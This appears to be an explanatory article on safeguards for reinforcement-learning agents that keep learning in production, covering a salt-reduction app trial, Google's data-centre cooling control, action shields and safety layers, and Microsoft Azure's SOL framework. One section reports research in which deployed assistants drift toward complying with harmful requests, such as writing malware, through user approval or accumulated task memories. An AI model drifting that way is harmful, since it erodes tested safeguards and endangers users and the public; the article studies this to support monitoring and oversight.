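# Safeguards for reinforcement-learning agents that keep learning in production

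## Agents that keep learning after release

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and changes its behaviour to earn more. Most developers who use it stop the learning before release. Others let the program keep adjusting itself from the rewards it collects in live use, which engineers call online learning. Such a program, called a learning agent, can adapt to a change in its surroundings even if its makers have not noticed it. It can also develop behaviour that nobody tested and that its operator would never have approved, so operators limit what it can do and keep a way to stop it.

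### How a learning agent works

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes a small, everyday case. LowSalt4Life 2 is a clinical trial of a phone app that helps people with high blood pressure eat less salt. The phone uses GPS to detect when a participant enters a grocery store or restaurant. In one arm of the trial, a learning agent then decides only whether to send a reminder.

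The agent bases each decision on the context, which is what the phone can detect at that moment: the time of day, the day of the week, the weather, what the participant seems to be doing, and whether they have opened the app in the past week. Its policy is the rule that turns each context into a probability of sending. For example, the policy might give 0.8 for a mild Saturday afternoon and 0.3 for a cold Monday morning. The phone then randomly chooses whether to send, using that probability. The reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

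The agent is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning, because it treats each arrival as a separate problem with one context, one action and one reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines contextual bandits by the condition that the action affects the reward but not which context comes next. This is only roughly true for reminders, because people who get too many stop paying attention. Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not account for such delayed effects.

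An agent that always took the action that looked best would never find out if it was wrong about the other one. Agents therefore explore, which means they sometimes deliberately try actions that do not look best. The salt trial explores using Thompson sampling. For each action, the algorithm keeps a spread of plausible values for the expected reward, draws one value from each spread, and takes the action with the higher draw. Suppose the data so far suggest that a reminder leads to an opening 30% of the time and silence 20%. With little data, the two spreads overlap a lot and silence often gets the higher draw, but this happens less often as more data narrow the spreads. The trial's designers capped the probability of the favoured action at 0.95 so that exploration would never stop altogether.

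The algorithm periodically refits its model to all the contexts, actions and rewards collected so far and produces a new policy, which then collects the next batch of data. In the trial, this happens two and four months after each participant joins. The designers saw little to gain from updating more often, because participants make only two to four relevant outings a week and fitting the model takes a lot of computation.

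### How often the policy changes

Other agents update far more often. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *SOL*, built an agent for Microsoft's cloud servers that decides when to run a processor above its normal speed and updates its policy every second. They tested it in experiments, and the agents then running in the Azure cloud did not yet learn on the server. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they release a new version of the company's Composer coding model as often as every five hours. The Oralytics trial, which sends people prompts about brushing their teeth, updated its policy weekly.

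Developers usually train a policy once and then freeze it. Cursor notes that most other providers of language models train on static datasets and give users a new model only every few months. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did not learn during the match. A frozen policy can still respond differently to different inputs, but events after its release do not change how it responds to any given input.

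### The case for never stopping

In *Position*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue that many of these frozen systems should be learning. They start from an existing definition, under which a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. Checkers does not qualify because researchers have solved it, and a program that holds the solution gains nothing from more play. Most deployed systems, though, operate in a world so complex that no policy the agent could store, or could find with its data and computing power, is best in every situation. An agent that settles on one policy therefore gives up reward it could have earned. If a reward signal still arrives after release, the agent can use it to do better. Behdin and colleagues call this combination of a limited agent and a continuing reward signal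 "measurable deployment".

They name four sources of change after release:

- The agent's own actions change its surroundings. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a passenger, that driver moves, and the next match starts from a different map. (Lyft's matching system learns online, and the company credits it with over $30 million a year in extra revenue.)
- The environment changes for reasons outside the agent's control, such as seasons, market shifts or ageing hardware.
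- Goals change, because regulators issue new rules or a company revises its priorities, and the reward has to change with them.
- New situations arise that training never covered, including rare disasters that an agent may have treated as impossible.

Changing goals don't quite belong on this list, because a new rule has no effect on the agent until a person rewrites the reward to reflect it. Until then, faster learning only speeds up the agent's progress toward the old goal.

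Behdin and colleagues studied changes in the environment with an experiment called the Rusting Pendulum. An agent applies a turning force to a rod hinged at one end and tries to hold it upright. At each step the reward is −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001F²), where θ is the angle from upright, ω the speed of rotation and F the force. The maximum reward is zero, for a motionless upright rod with no force applied. The researchers then added friction at the hinge that grows roughly with the square of time, as rust might. One agent kept learning through a single run of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further learning.

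The frozen copies did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum once the learner had converged. They got worse on a pendulum with a rusting hinge, because copies frozen while friction was low had never learned to apply the larger forces that a stiff hinge needs. The learner stayed close to the best possible performance, and the trend held across 30 separate runs.

This experiment clearly demonstrates something few people would dispute. Behdin and colleagues chose an environment that changes faster than the frozen copies can follow, and they acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap. The bigger limitation for safety is that the only thing that can go wrong is a low score, because the pendulum's reward measures exactly what the experimenters want and no force available to the agent is off limits.

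### The objection from testing

Engineers can test a fixed policy before release by running it through as many cases as they like, cataloguing its failures and putting bounds on its performance. Behdin and colleagues raise this as an objection to agents that keep learning. They reply that conditions change anyway, so a fixed policy either degrades, perhaps unsafely, or needs people to retrain it, and both carry risks. They add that a learner might adapt to new safety rules, while a frozen model would need retraining from scratch.

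They are right that a fixed policy decays, but the reply compares it with a learner that works. Their definition concerns the *best* agents, and the best agent in a changing world may well never stop learning. A company's actual agent could be a good deal worse, and one bad update can leave it performing below the frozen version it replaced. A middle course is to retrain regularly and test each version before release. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to adapt, and object mainly to people deciding when and how it happens. But people can test the agent when they step in to make those decisions.

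The argument applies only where the reward "can be trusted", which excludes the cases that worry safety engineers most. The same paper's advice to practitioners includes monitoring safety constraints and keeping fallback policies ready in case the learner misbehaves. This is sensible, but somebody still has to build and test a policy the operator can trust without the learner.

### Why testing before release falls short

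Even so, testing a learning agent once is not enough. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that updates itself according to what satisfies its users. Before release, testers confirm that it refuses to write malware. After release, some users push back when it refuses, most of them for honest reasons, so giving way tends to earn approval. Over thousands of conversations, it refuses less and less. The test results no longer apply to the assistant in use, even though nobody attacked it.

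How far repeated testing can fix this depends on what the agent does and how often it updates. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues point out in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that developers can comprehensively test a learner with well-defined tasks after every update, but not a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. The salt trial's agent is very narrow. All its contexts are combinations of categories, so the team can list every one in a table with the probability of sending a reminder. Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves time to run its test suites on each new version, but a one-second cycle does not, and Wang and colleagues accept that models which learn from customers' workloads "cannot be fully vetted offline".

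Exploration creates a separate difficulty because the agent will sooner or later try every action that exploration allows. The operator has to be able to tolerate all of these actions, including those the current policy rates as poor. In the salt trial, the worst an exploratory choice can do is send a pointless reminder or omit a needed one. The processor agent makes one decision a second and picks a speed at random 10% of the time, or about 8,640 times a day. Running a processor too fast wastes power and can shorten the life of the hardware.

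A faulty sensor misleads a frozen policy for as long as the fault lasts, but a learning agent also builds the false readings into its policy and may keep choosing badly after the sensor recovers. Wang and colleagues warn that even small amounts of bad data can corrupt a model. The error can also persist because the policy determines which data the agent collects next. If a logging fault led the salt app to estimate that reminders never work, it would cut them to 5% of arrivals. At three outings a week, a participant would get one reminder in roughly seven weeks, and only those reminders could provide the evidence to correct the mistake.

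Learning can make an agent less safe even when nothing is wrong with the data. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language-model agents build up a memory of harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. For agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the success rate of harmful requests on a web-browsing test rose from 37% to 51%. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the content of the memories caused the increase. They argue that a record of completed tasks pushes an agent to act rather than refuse. These agents had fixed weights and did not train on a reward, so the result applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) comes a little closer, since it covers models that retrain on data they generate. Those models became less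 safe even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

### The highest reward and the acceptable policy

All of this matters more because higher reward does not always mean behaviour that the operator likes better. Let Π be the set of policies the agent could adopt, and J(π) the expected reward of a policy π. The agent searches Π for the policy with the highest J. The operator cares about a smaller set, A, of acceptable policies, which are those it would allow to run given all its requirements, including safety, law, cost and promises to customers. The highest-reward policy is certain to be in A only if every policy outside A has a lower expected reward than the best one inside, which is a demanding condition for a reward that usually measures one thing.

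In the salt trial, limiting the agent to acceptable policies can lower reward slightly. If a reminder raises the chance of an opening from 20% to 30% in some context, the highest-reward policy sends a reminder every time, for an expected reward of 0.30 per arrival. The trial team ruled that policy out because they need some arrivals without reminders to work out afterwards when reminders helped. The best policy they accept sends a reminder 95% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.295 per arrival, which is 0.005 lower. In simulation, Gonzalez and colleagues score their algorithm against this capped policy, not the unrestricted one.

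The same trial shows how a reward can miss its purpose. The team wants people to eat less salt, but the phone can only measure whether they open the app. Late in the study, a participant who has learned to pick low-salt food may no longer need the app. Reminders would then go unanswered, and the agent might send fewer than the team would like. The team foresaw this and used knowledge that the reward does not contain to judge it acceptable, partly because people tire of reminders.

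Behdin and colleagues define acceptability by performance alone. In the notation above, A becomes the set of policies with J(π) above some threshold. The highest-reward policy is then acceptable whenever any policy is, so the gap vanishes by definition. Wang and colleagues assess acceptability separately from reward. Their agents learn from one measure, while a separate check monitors harm to customers and applies a limit that the business has chosen.

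Writing requirements into the reward as penalties sometimes helps, and Gonzalez and colleagues suggest a penalty for each message in future trials. But an agent that maximises expected reward will violate a requirement whenever the gain is larger than the penalty. Somebody also has to think of each requirement beforehand and find a way to measure it.

Operators add safeguards outside the reward. A hard limit blocks actions beyond a set bound, whatever reward the agent expects from them. An independent check measures harm separately from the reward and can overrule the agent. A fallback policy is a simple, trusted rule that takes over when the learner fails or someone switches it off. A checkpoint is a saved version of the policy that engineers can test, release or restore. Drift monitoring tracks changes over time in the inputs, the environment, the reward or the policy. A decision log records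 each decision and its propensity, which is the probability with which the policy chose that action. Engineers can use the log to reconstruct what happened and estimate how a different policy would have performed. A kill switch stops the agent from acting and puts the system into a defined safe state.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends testing each update against past failures and releasing it in stages, with criteria for automatic rollback. It notes that these safeguards slow improvement. This is a real drawback for an agent whose main advantage is that it adapts quickly. The survey suggests matching the release tests to the stakes, with strict tests where an agent's actions can do serious harm and looser ones where it can only read.

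## Google's cooling control: hard limits on actions

Cooling plants remove the heat that data-centre servers produce. Chillers cool water by refrigeration, pumps circulate the water, and cooling towers release heat outdoors by evaporation. Operators control the plant through setpoints, which are targets such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. A program that learns to choose good setpoints can save a lot of energy. But a cooling plant uses the least energy when it is switched off, so a policy that only minimised energy would let the servers overheat. Google therefore limited the actions its program could take.

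### From advice to direct control

The first version only recommended actions. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a group of neural networks trained on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to ensure that the recommendations would not break an operating limit. In tests at a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

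Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out themselves. They learned some new practices, such as spreading the load across more equipment, but the work took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether Google could get similar savings without that work. Two years later, Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres.

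Every five minutes, Google's system feeds a snapshot of the plant from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted use among those that meet its safety constraints and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks the instructions again before carrying them out.

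Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms:

- The agent estimates its confidence in each possible action, of which there are billions, and drops the ones with low confidence.
- Two layers of software verify the chosen actions. The cloud system checks them against constraints that the operators defined, and the local control system checks them against its own.
- The cloud system and the plant stay in constant communication, presumably so that each notices quickly if the other goes silent.
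- Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety constraints.
- If the AI system does violate one, control fails over automatically to a neutral state.
- Transfers during a failover are smooth, to spare the plant sudden changes.
- Conventional rules and heuristics stand ready as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

The local check is the clearest example of a hard limit, because it runs on the site's own control system and works even if the neural networks are badly wrong. The confidence estimates offer weaker protection, since they come from the agent itself.

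When direct control began, the cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline. Nine months later it was around 30% more efficient, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data. But they compare the system with the historical baseline, not with a conventional controller running over the same months, so changes to the software or the plant could explain part of the gain.

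They also write that they purposely confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and that they planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Google accepted smaller savings in exchange for safety and reliability, though the post doesn't include an estimate of how much smaller they were.

Researchers disagree about whether Google's cooling controller uses reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it learns from reward. It might instead use predictive control, in which a program optimises its next actions using a model of the plant. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, call their algorithm reinforcement learning and describe it as similar to the one in Google's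 data centres. The distinction matters little for safety, because either kind of controller changes its choices as it collects more data.

### How the limits worked in two buildings

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, give much more detail than the 2018 post. Their agent, BCOOLER, ran the chiller plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. The reward was the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. The team retrained the model daily, which could change the policy each time.

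The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings, called observation constraints. Only the action constraints are hard limits, because they bound settings directly and software can enforce them with certainty. For example, a chiller's setpoint had to lie between 40 and 52°F. An observation constraint might require the water in a shared pipe to stay below 45°F, but no controller can guarantee this because weather and demand also affect the water.

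At each step, the software generated up to about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied every action constraint. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the constrained sensor readings for each combination over the next 15 minutes. The agent threw out any combination for which

μ + σ > u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions for a reading, σ is their standard deviation and u is the upper limit. Suppose the limit is 45°F. A combination with an average prediction of 44.2°F and a standard deviation of 0.5 passes, because the sum is 44.7. One with a lower average of 44.0°F but a standard deviation of 1.5 fails, because the sum is 45.5. This makes the agent cautious about actions it knows little about. However, σ measures how much the networks disagree, and ten networks that learned from the same faulty data can agree on a wrong answer.

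The agent usually chose the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. It explored 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day, by choosing at random while favoring promising actions it was unsure about. These choices came from the same filtered set, so exploration could never break an action constraint.

Writing the constraints was hard because facility managers could tell when something was wrong but had never needed to express all their rules as inequalities. Some of the rules conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action, and others were too strict. The team found the overly strict ones by comparing the agent with the building's existing rule-based controller, which sometimes took actions that the agent would also have taken if its constraints had allowed them. They then worked with Trane to relax those constraints. Because the trusted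 controller already operated outside these safety rules, the team had a reason to loosen them besides the fact that they restricted the agent.

The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the agent took over only after an operator flipped a switch. The rule-based controller automatically regained control if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also disable the agent by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to re-enable it.

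To measure the savings, the team alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the commercial complex. Both controllers sometimes broke the observation constraints, at about the same rate.

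This is stronger evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison, because both controllers faced nearly the same conditions. However, the tests ran between the cooler and warmer seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment has little spare capacity. BCOOLER's savings also grew over time, and Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and cooler weather as possible reasons. The cause of the rise from 12 to 30% at Google is similarly uncertain.

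### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

There is still little published evidence from live plants. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that deployment evidence has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the most substantial recent test. The controller ran the air-cooling units of a commercial data centre for a total of 2,000 hours, saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy and broke no safety constraint. It learned its policy from historical logs rather than by trial and error on the live plant.

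Commercial systems go further, according to their makers. Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* traces the company to 2019 and a team that included Jim Gao, who co-wrote both Google posts. In March 2026, Phaidra announced agents for liquid-cooled AI data centres. The company reports that in live tests with NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave, the agents cut temperature overshoots during sudden jumps in load by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional controllers. Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, advertises a "self-learning" agent that continuously adapts to workloads and ageing hardware.

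Yet some operators still want a system that only gives advice. Salivio (2026) reports in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that Aligned Data Centers is deploying another Phaidra product, Prism, as a read-only system that spots irregularities and offers guidance. Google took a similar approach when it started in 2016.

An agent can also start by giving advice and take control later. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes that developers first train an agent and build its guardrails in simulation, then test it with real hardware. Next, the agent would run in "shadow mode" at a live data centre, where engineers log the decisions it computes and compare them with the existing controller's. After that, it would get supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant.

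### Penalties or outside limits?

Zhan and colleagues put their temperature limits into the reward, so exceeding a limit is penalized but not prohibited. For each sensor, the reward falls by an amount proportional to ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), where T is the temperature and ρ the safety threshold. This expression rises smoothly, from 0.31 one degree below the threshold to 0.69 at the threshold and 1.31 one degree above it.

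Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, point out that an agent which learns from penalties has to break the rules often enough for the penalties to affect its behaviour. This is a reason to put limits outside the reward. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the same argument about data-centre cooling. Zhan and colleagues' system worked for 2,000 hours without such limits, but it largely avoided the problem by learning from the logs of conventional controllers. An agent that explores on the live plant can't avoid it.

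Dalal and colleagues compared penalties with hard limits in four simulated tasks, in which an agent steers a ball or a spaceship without leaving a confined region. They tried six versions of a penalty for going near the boundary, and every version led to a significant number of violations. An agent with limits outside the reward had none in ten runs of each task. It also earned more reward, partly because each violation ended an episode and left the other agents with less practice. These tasks are very different from running a chiller plant, but the review of data-centre methods also reports that correcting actions led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties did.

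### Masks, replacements and projections

An action mask, such as BCOOLER's filter, removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) give a formal version, which they call a pre-shield. They define the risk of an action in a given state as the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The mask permits actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. In one of their examples, δ is 0.05 and they calculate risk over the next 15 steps.

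Alternatively, a shield can let the agent choose freely and replace the action if its risk is above δ. The engineer chooses the replacement, which could be a fixed action such as braking, the safest action available, or the permitted action with the highest expected reward. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) write in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that replacement is often the easiest method to implement and that it performed best in a recent benchmark. But they warn that a shield that waits until the last moment to intervene can make a system oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their shield checks several steps ahead and simulates what would follow from different safe actions before picking one.

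Projection suits continuous settings, such as temperatures, because it moves an unsafe action to the nearest permitted one. The simplest version clips a number to a range. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu et al., 2018) describes clipping in a separate Google system that controls fans and water valves on the server floor. While exploring, the system changed each control at random by no more than a fixed step, then clipped the result to a range that past data suggested was safe.

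Clipping isn't enough when the limit applies to a result of the action, like the temperature of the water a few minutes later. Dalal and colleagues handle this with a safety layer, a short calculation that sits between the policy and the equipment. It first predicts the quantity to be limited using a linear model:

c′ ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the current reading, c′ is the next one, a is the action, and g is how strongly the action affects the reading. A neural network estimates g from the current state. If C is the limit, the layer looks for the action a* closest to a that keeps c′ at or below C. When at most one limit is in play at a time, the answer is

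λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g)), and a* = a − λg.

Suppose the supply water and a chiller's setpoint are both at 44°F, the limit for the water is 45°F, and the action is a change in the setpoint. Each degree added to the setpoint is expected to warm the water by 0.5°F over the next step, so g = 0.5. The agent proposes raising the setpoint by 4 degrees. The predicted water temperature is 44 + 0.5 × 4 = 46°F, which is 1°F over the limit. The layer computes λ = (2 + 44 − 45) / 0.25 = 4 and a* = 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2. It raises the setpoint by only 2 degrees, to 46°F, which lowers the predicted water temperature to exactly 45°F. If the agent had proposed a change of 1 degree, λ would have been zero and the layer would not have changed the action.

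With several setpoints, g and a become lists of numbers, and the formula makes the largest changes to the settings that affect the temperature most. Suppose two chillers have effects of 0.6 and 0.2 and the agent proposes raising both by 3 degrees. The layer reduces the increases to 0.9 and 2.3 degrees, which again brings the water to 45°F. Real equipment accepts settings only in steps, so engineers would need to round these numbers in the safe direction.

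### Limits that hold only on average

Another way to state a safety requirement is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent that moves between states by taking actions. The constrained version adds a cost c for each step and asks for the policy that solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, r is the reward, d is the cost budget, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The constraint applies to the expected total, so a policy can meet it and still produce a single bad outcome.

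Suppose, ignoring γ, that the cost is 1 for each five-minute step in which the water is above 45°F, and that the budget is an average of one such step a day. A policy that slightly overshoots for five minutes every day meets this budget, and so does one that is perfect for 99 days and then leaves the water too warm for 100 steps in a row, or more than eight hours. The constraint does not distinguish between the two policies, although a data centre operator would accept the first much more readily.

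Dalal and colleagues use the same framework but require the limit to hold in every state the agent visits. They rejected an earlier method because it met its limits only on average. Limiting the average makes sense for harm that accumulates, such as wear on a machine from switching on and off, but not when a single violation can do the damage.

### Which action earned the reward?

Overriding an agent creates a problem for its learning. In the example above, the agent proposed raising the setpoint by 4 degrees and the safety layer raised it by 2. If the plant then used 300 kilowatts, the learning algorithm has to record this result against one of the two actions.

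The agent could attribute the result to the action it proposed and treat the safety layer as part of the plant. The record is then accurate in a sense, since proposing 4 degrees does lead to 300 kilowatts. But proposing 2 or 6 degrees leads to the same result, so the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. The record also goes out of date when someone changes the layer. Luo and colleagues took this approach to the building's own control system, which could modify BCOOLER's actions before passing them to the equipment. During the live tests, engineers several times changed the software that turned those actions into commands, so older data may no longer have matched the system.

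Crediting the executed action avoids this, and Jin and colleagues do so when they update their agent's model of its environment. The data then describe what the equipment does. But the agent learns nothing about the action it proposed. If it overestimates the value of raising the setpoint by 4 degrees, experience will never correct the estimate, and the shield will have to intervene every time the agent proposes it. A small penalty for each override would discourage such proposals, but someone would have to choose its size.

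Dalal and colleagues build the safety layer into the policy itself. Because the correction is a simple formula, the training algorithm can account for it when adjusting the neural network. In their recordings of the spaceship, the layer intervened less and less as the agent learned the manoeuvres for itself. A mask mostly avoids the problem, because the agent can choose only actions the mask allows.

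Whatever the method, the decision log should contain both the action the policy proposed and the action the system executed. Suppose a policy proposes a change of 2 degrees with probability 0.5, 4 degrees with probability 0.3 and 6 degrees with probability 0.2, and the layer turns all three into 2 degrees. The propensity of the executed action is 1, not 0.5. An engineer who saw only the policy's probabilities would think the system had been exploring when it was making the same change every time.

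### Wrong models and empty safe sets

A shield that relies on predictions can allow unsafe actions if its model of the plant is wrong. In the worked example, the layer assumed that each degree on the setpoint warms the water by 0.5°F. If the true figure is 0.8°F, the 2-degree change it allowed brings the water to 45.6°F, which is over the limit. Dalal and colleagues allow for such errors by giving the layer a stricter limit than the real one. With a limit of 44.5°F, the layer would have allowed a change of only 1 degree, and the water would have reached 44.8°F. When the model is right, this margin gives up some savings.

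A good model is hard to learn from ordinary operating data, because conventional controllers take much the same actions all the time. Early versions of BCOOLER's model ignored the actions and predicted everything from the state of the plant. Such a model predicts the same water temperature for every candidate action, so a filter that uses it will pass all of them or none. Luo and colleagues found this fault with tests that varied one setting at a time and checked whether the predictions changed as experts expected. These tests became their main criterion for deploying a new model.

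Lazic and colleagues had the same difficulty on the server floor. A model trained on a week of normal operation controlled temperatures and pressures less accurately than one trained on three hours of deliberate exploration, despite having 56 times as much data. Shields therefore need data from exploration, the activity they are supposed to make safe. While collecting this data, Lazic and colleagues limited actions to fixed ranges and step sizes, which don't require a model.

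The plant can also change after the model has learned it. At one of Luo and colleagues' sites, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER learned that it could save energy by setting the chiller to 47°F and still keep the water in the pipe at the 45°F limit. If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 47°F until the model adjusted. Monitoring the actual water temperature would stop this, but the fixed range of 40 to 52°F would not, because 47°F is within it.

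One response is to test policies in a detailed simulation of the plant, often called a digital twin, before letting them act. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) combines projection with such tests. But a digital twin is another model, and Zhan and colleagues argue that accurate simulators of server rooms are exceptionally hard to build. The mathematical guarantees of formal shields like Pranger and Könighofer's also hold only if the model is right, and building one takes considerable expertise.

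Sometimes no safe action exists. Suppose that on a hot day the supply water has reached 47°F, the chiller's setpoint is 42°F and the lowest permitted setpoint is 40°F. If each degree cut from the setpoint cools the water by 0.5°F in one step, getting back to 45°F in one step would take a 4-degree cut, but only 2 degrees are available. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then permits the least risky actions, even though they exceed the threshold. BCOOLER handed control back to the rule-based controller whenever its constraints ruled out every action. That controller may then take over a plant that is already too warm, so operators need to test it from bad starting conditions as well as normal ones.

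## Microsoft Azure's server agents: independent checks and safe defaults

Google's engineers could write limits for a cooling plant because they knew what the plant had to do, but Microsoft's engineers often don't know what the servers of Azure, the company's cloud platform, are doing. Customers rent virtual machines, simulated computers that share a physical server, and Microsoft treats the software inside them as private. An agent that has learned to run a server well for one customer may run it badly for the next. Wang and colleagues therefore designed SOL, a framework for building learning agents, on the assumption that the learned model will sometimes be wrong.

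### Learning on the server

Azure's servers run small management programs alongside the virtual machines. Wang and colleagues counted 77 of these programs, which do jobs such as installing updates, watching for faults and limiting power. They judged that 35% could benefit from learning on the server.

Some of these models have to learn on the server because a central service that trained and tested them before release would be too slow. One of SOL's agents predicts processor demand 25 milliseconds ahead, and a prediction sent over the network could arrive after the demand had changed. A central service would also have to receive a lot of data. Scanning the memory of one 16 GB virtual machine every 300 milliseconds produces 100 MB a minute. When a model learns on the server, however, a bad one can affect customers before any engineer has inspected it.

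The management programs also run at low priority. One might get 1% of the processor and 200 MB of memory, and the server can pause it without warning when customer demand is high. Even an accurate model can then do harm because its predictions arrive late.

### Two separate loops

SOL splits each agent into two parts that run independently. The Model collects data, learns and makes predictions, and the Actuator changes the server's settings. The Model sends its predictions to the Actuator through a queue. The Actuator does very little computing, so it can usually keep working when the Model stalls.

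Developers write short functions, and SOL runs them on a schedule. In each round, or epoch, CollectData takes readings and ValidateData checks each one, for example by testing whether it lies in a possible range. Only readings that pass reach the model. When there are enough valid readings, the model updates and makes a prediction. If too few valid readings arrive in time, SOL skips the update and uses DefaultPredict, a cautious rule written by the developer.

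Every few epochs, AssessModel tests whether the model is accurate enough. While the model fails this test, SOL withholds its predictions and sends default ones to the Actuator. The model keeps learning, and SOL uses its predictions again once it passes.

Every prediction has an expiry time, including the default ones, because they also depend on recent readings. If no fresh prediction arrives within a set time, the Actuator takes a safe action that the developer chose in advance. Without this rule, a stalled Model would leave the server in the state produced by the last prediction.

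AssessPerformance checks for harm to customers or the server independently of the Model's internal state. When it finds too much, SOL calls Mitigate to reduce the harm and halts the Actuator until the problem has passed. Wang and colleagues call this check the last line of defence because it often detects harm only after it has begun. AssessModel can catch a bad model earlier.

CleanUp is the kill switch. It works whether the agent is healthy, frozen or already crashed, and running it twice does no damage. On-call engineers can use it without knowing how the agent works, which is important because different teams write the platform's agents.

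### SmartOverclock

The SmartOverclock agent decides when to run a processor above its normal speed. A higher speed helps a program that is busy calculating but does almost nothing for one that is waiting for a disk. Each second, the agent reads the rate at which the virtual machine's processor cores execute instructions. It combines this rate with the current speed to calculate its state and reward.

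SmartOverclock uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, γ is the weight on future reward and η sets how far the estimate moves. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. Suppose the estimate for the top speed is 10, the reward is 4, the best estimate in the new state is 8, γ is 0.5 and η is 0.1. The observed value is 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, so the estimate falls from 10 to 9.8.

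In the experiments, the agent chose between 1.5 GHz, the normal speed, and 1.9 or 2.3 GHz. It made one choice in ten at random, and four safeguards watched over it:

| Safeguard | What it measures | What happens when it fires |
|---|---|---|
| ValidateData | Whether each reading is within its possible range | SOL discards the reading |
| AssessModel | The reward observed when overclocking, minus the reward expected at normal speed, averaged over 10 epochs | SOL replaces the model's choices with 1.5 GHz, but random exploration continues |
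| Prediction expiry | Whether a fresh prediction has arrived within 5 seconds | The Actuator sets 1.5 GHz |
| AssessPerformance | The share of processor cycles spent on work, over the past 100 seconds | Mitigate sets every core to 1.5 GHz |

AssessPerformance calculates this share as

α = (unhalted cycles − stalled cycles) / total cycles.

A core is unhalted when it is awake, and stalled when it is awake but waiting, often for data from memory. If a core is awake for 900 of 1,000 cycles and stalled for 700 of them, α is 0.2, and a higher clock speed would mostly add cycles spent waiting. The safeguard triggers when the 90th percentile of α drops below a threshold, meaning α has been below it for at least 90% of the period. When an idle machine becomes busy again, about ten seconds of activity are enough to release the safeguard.

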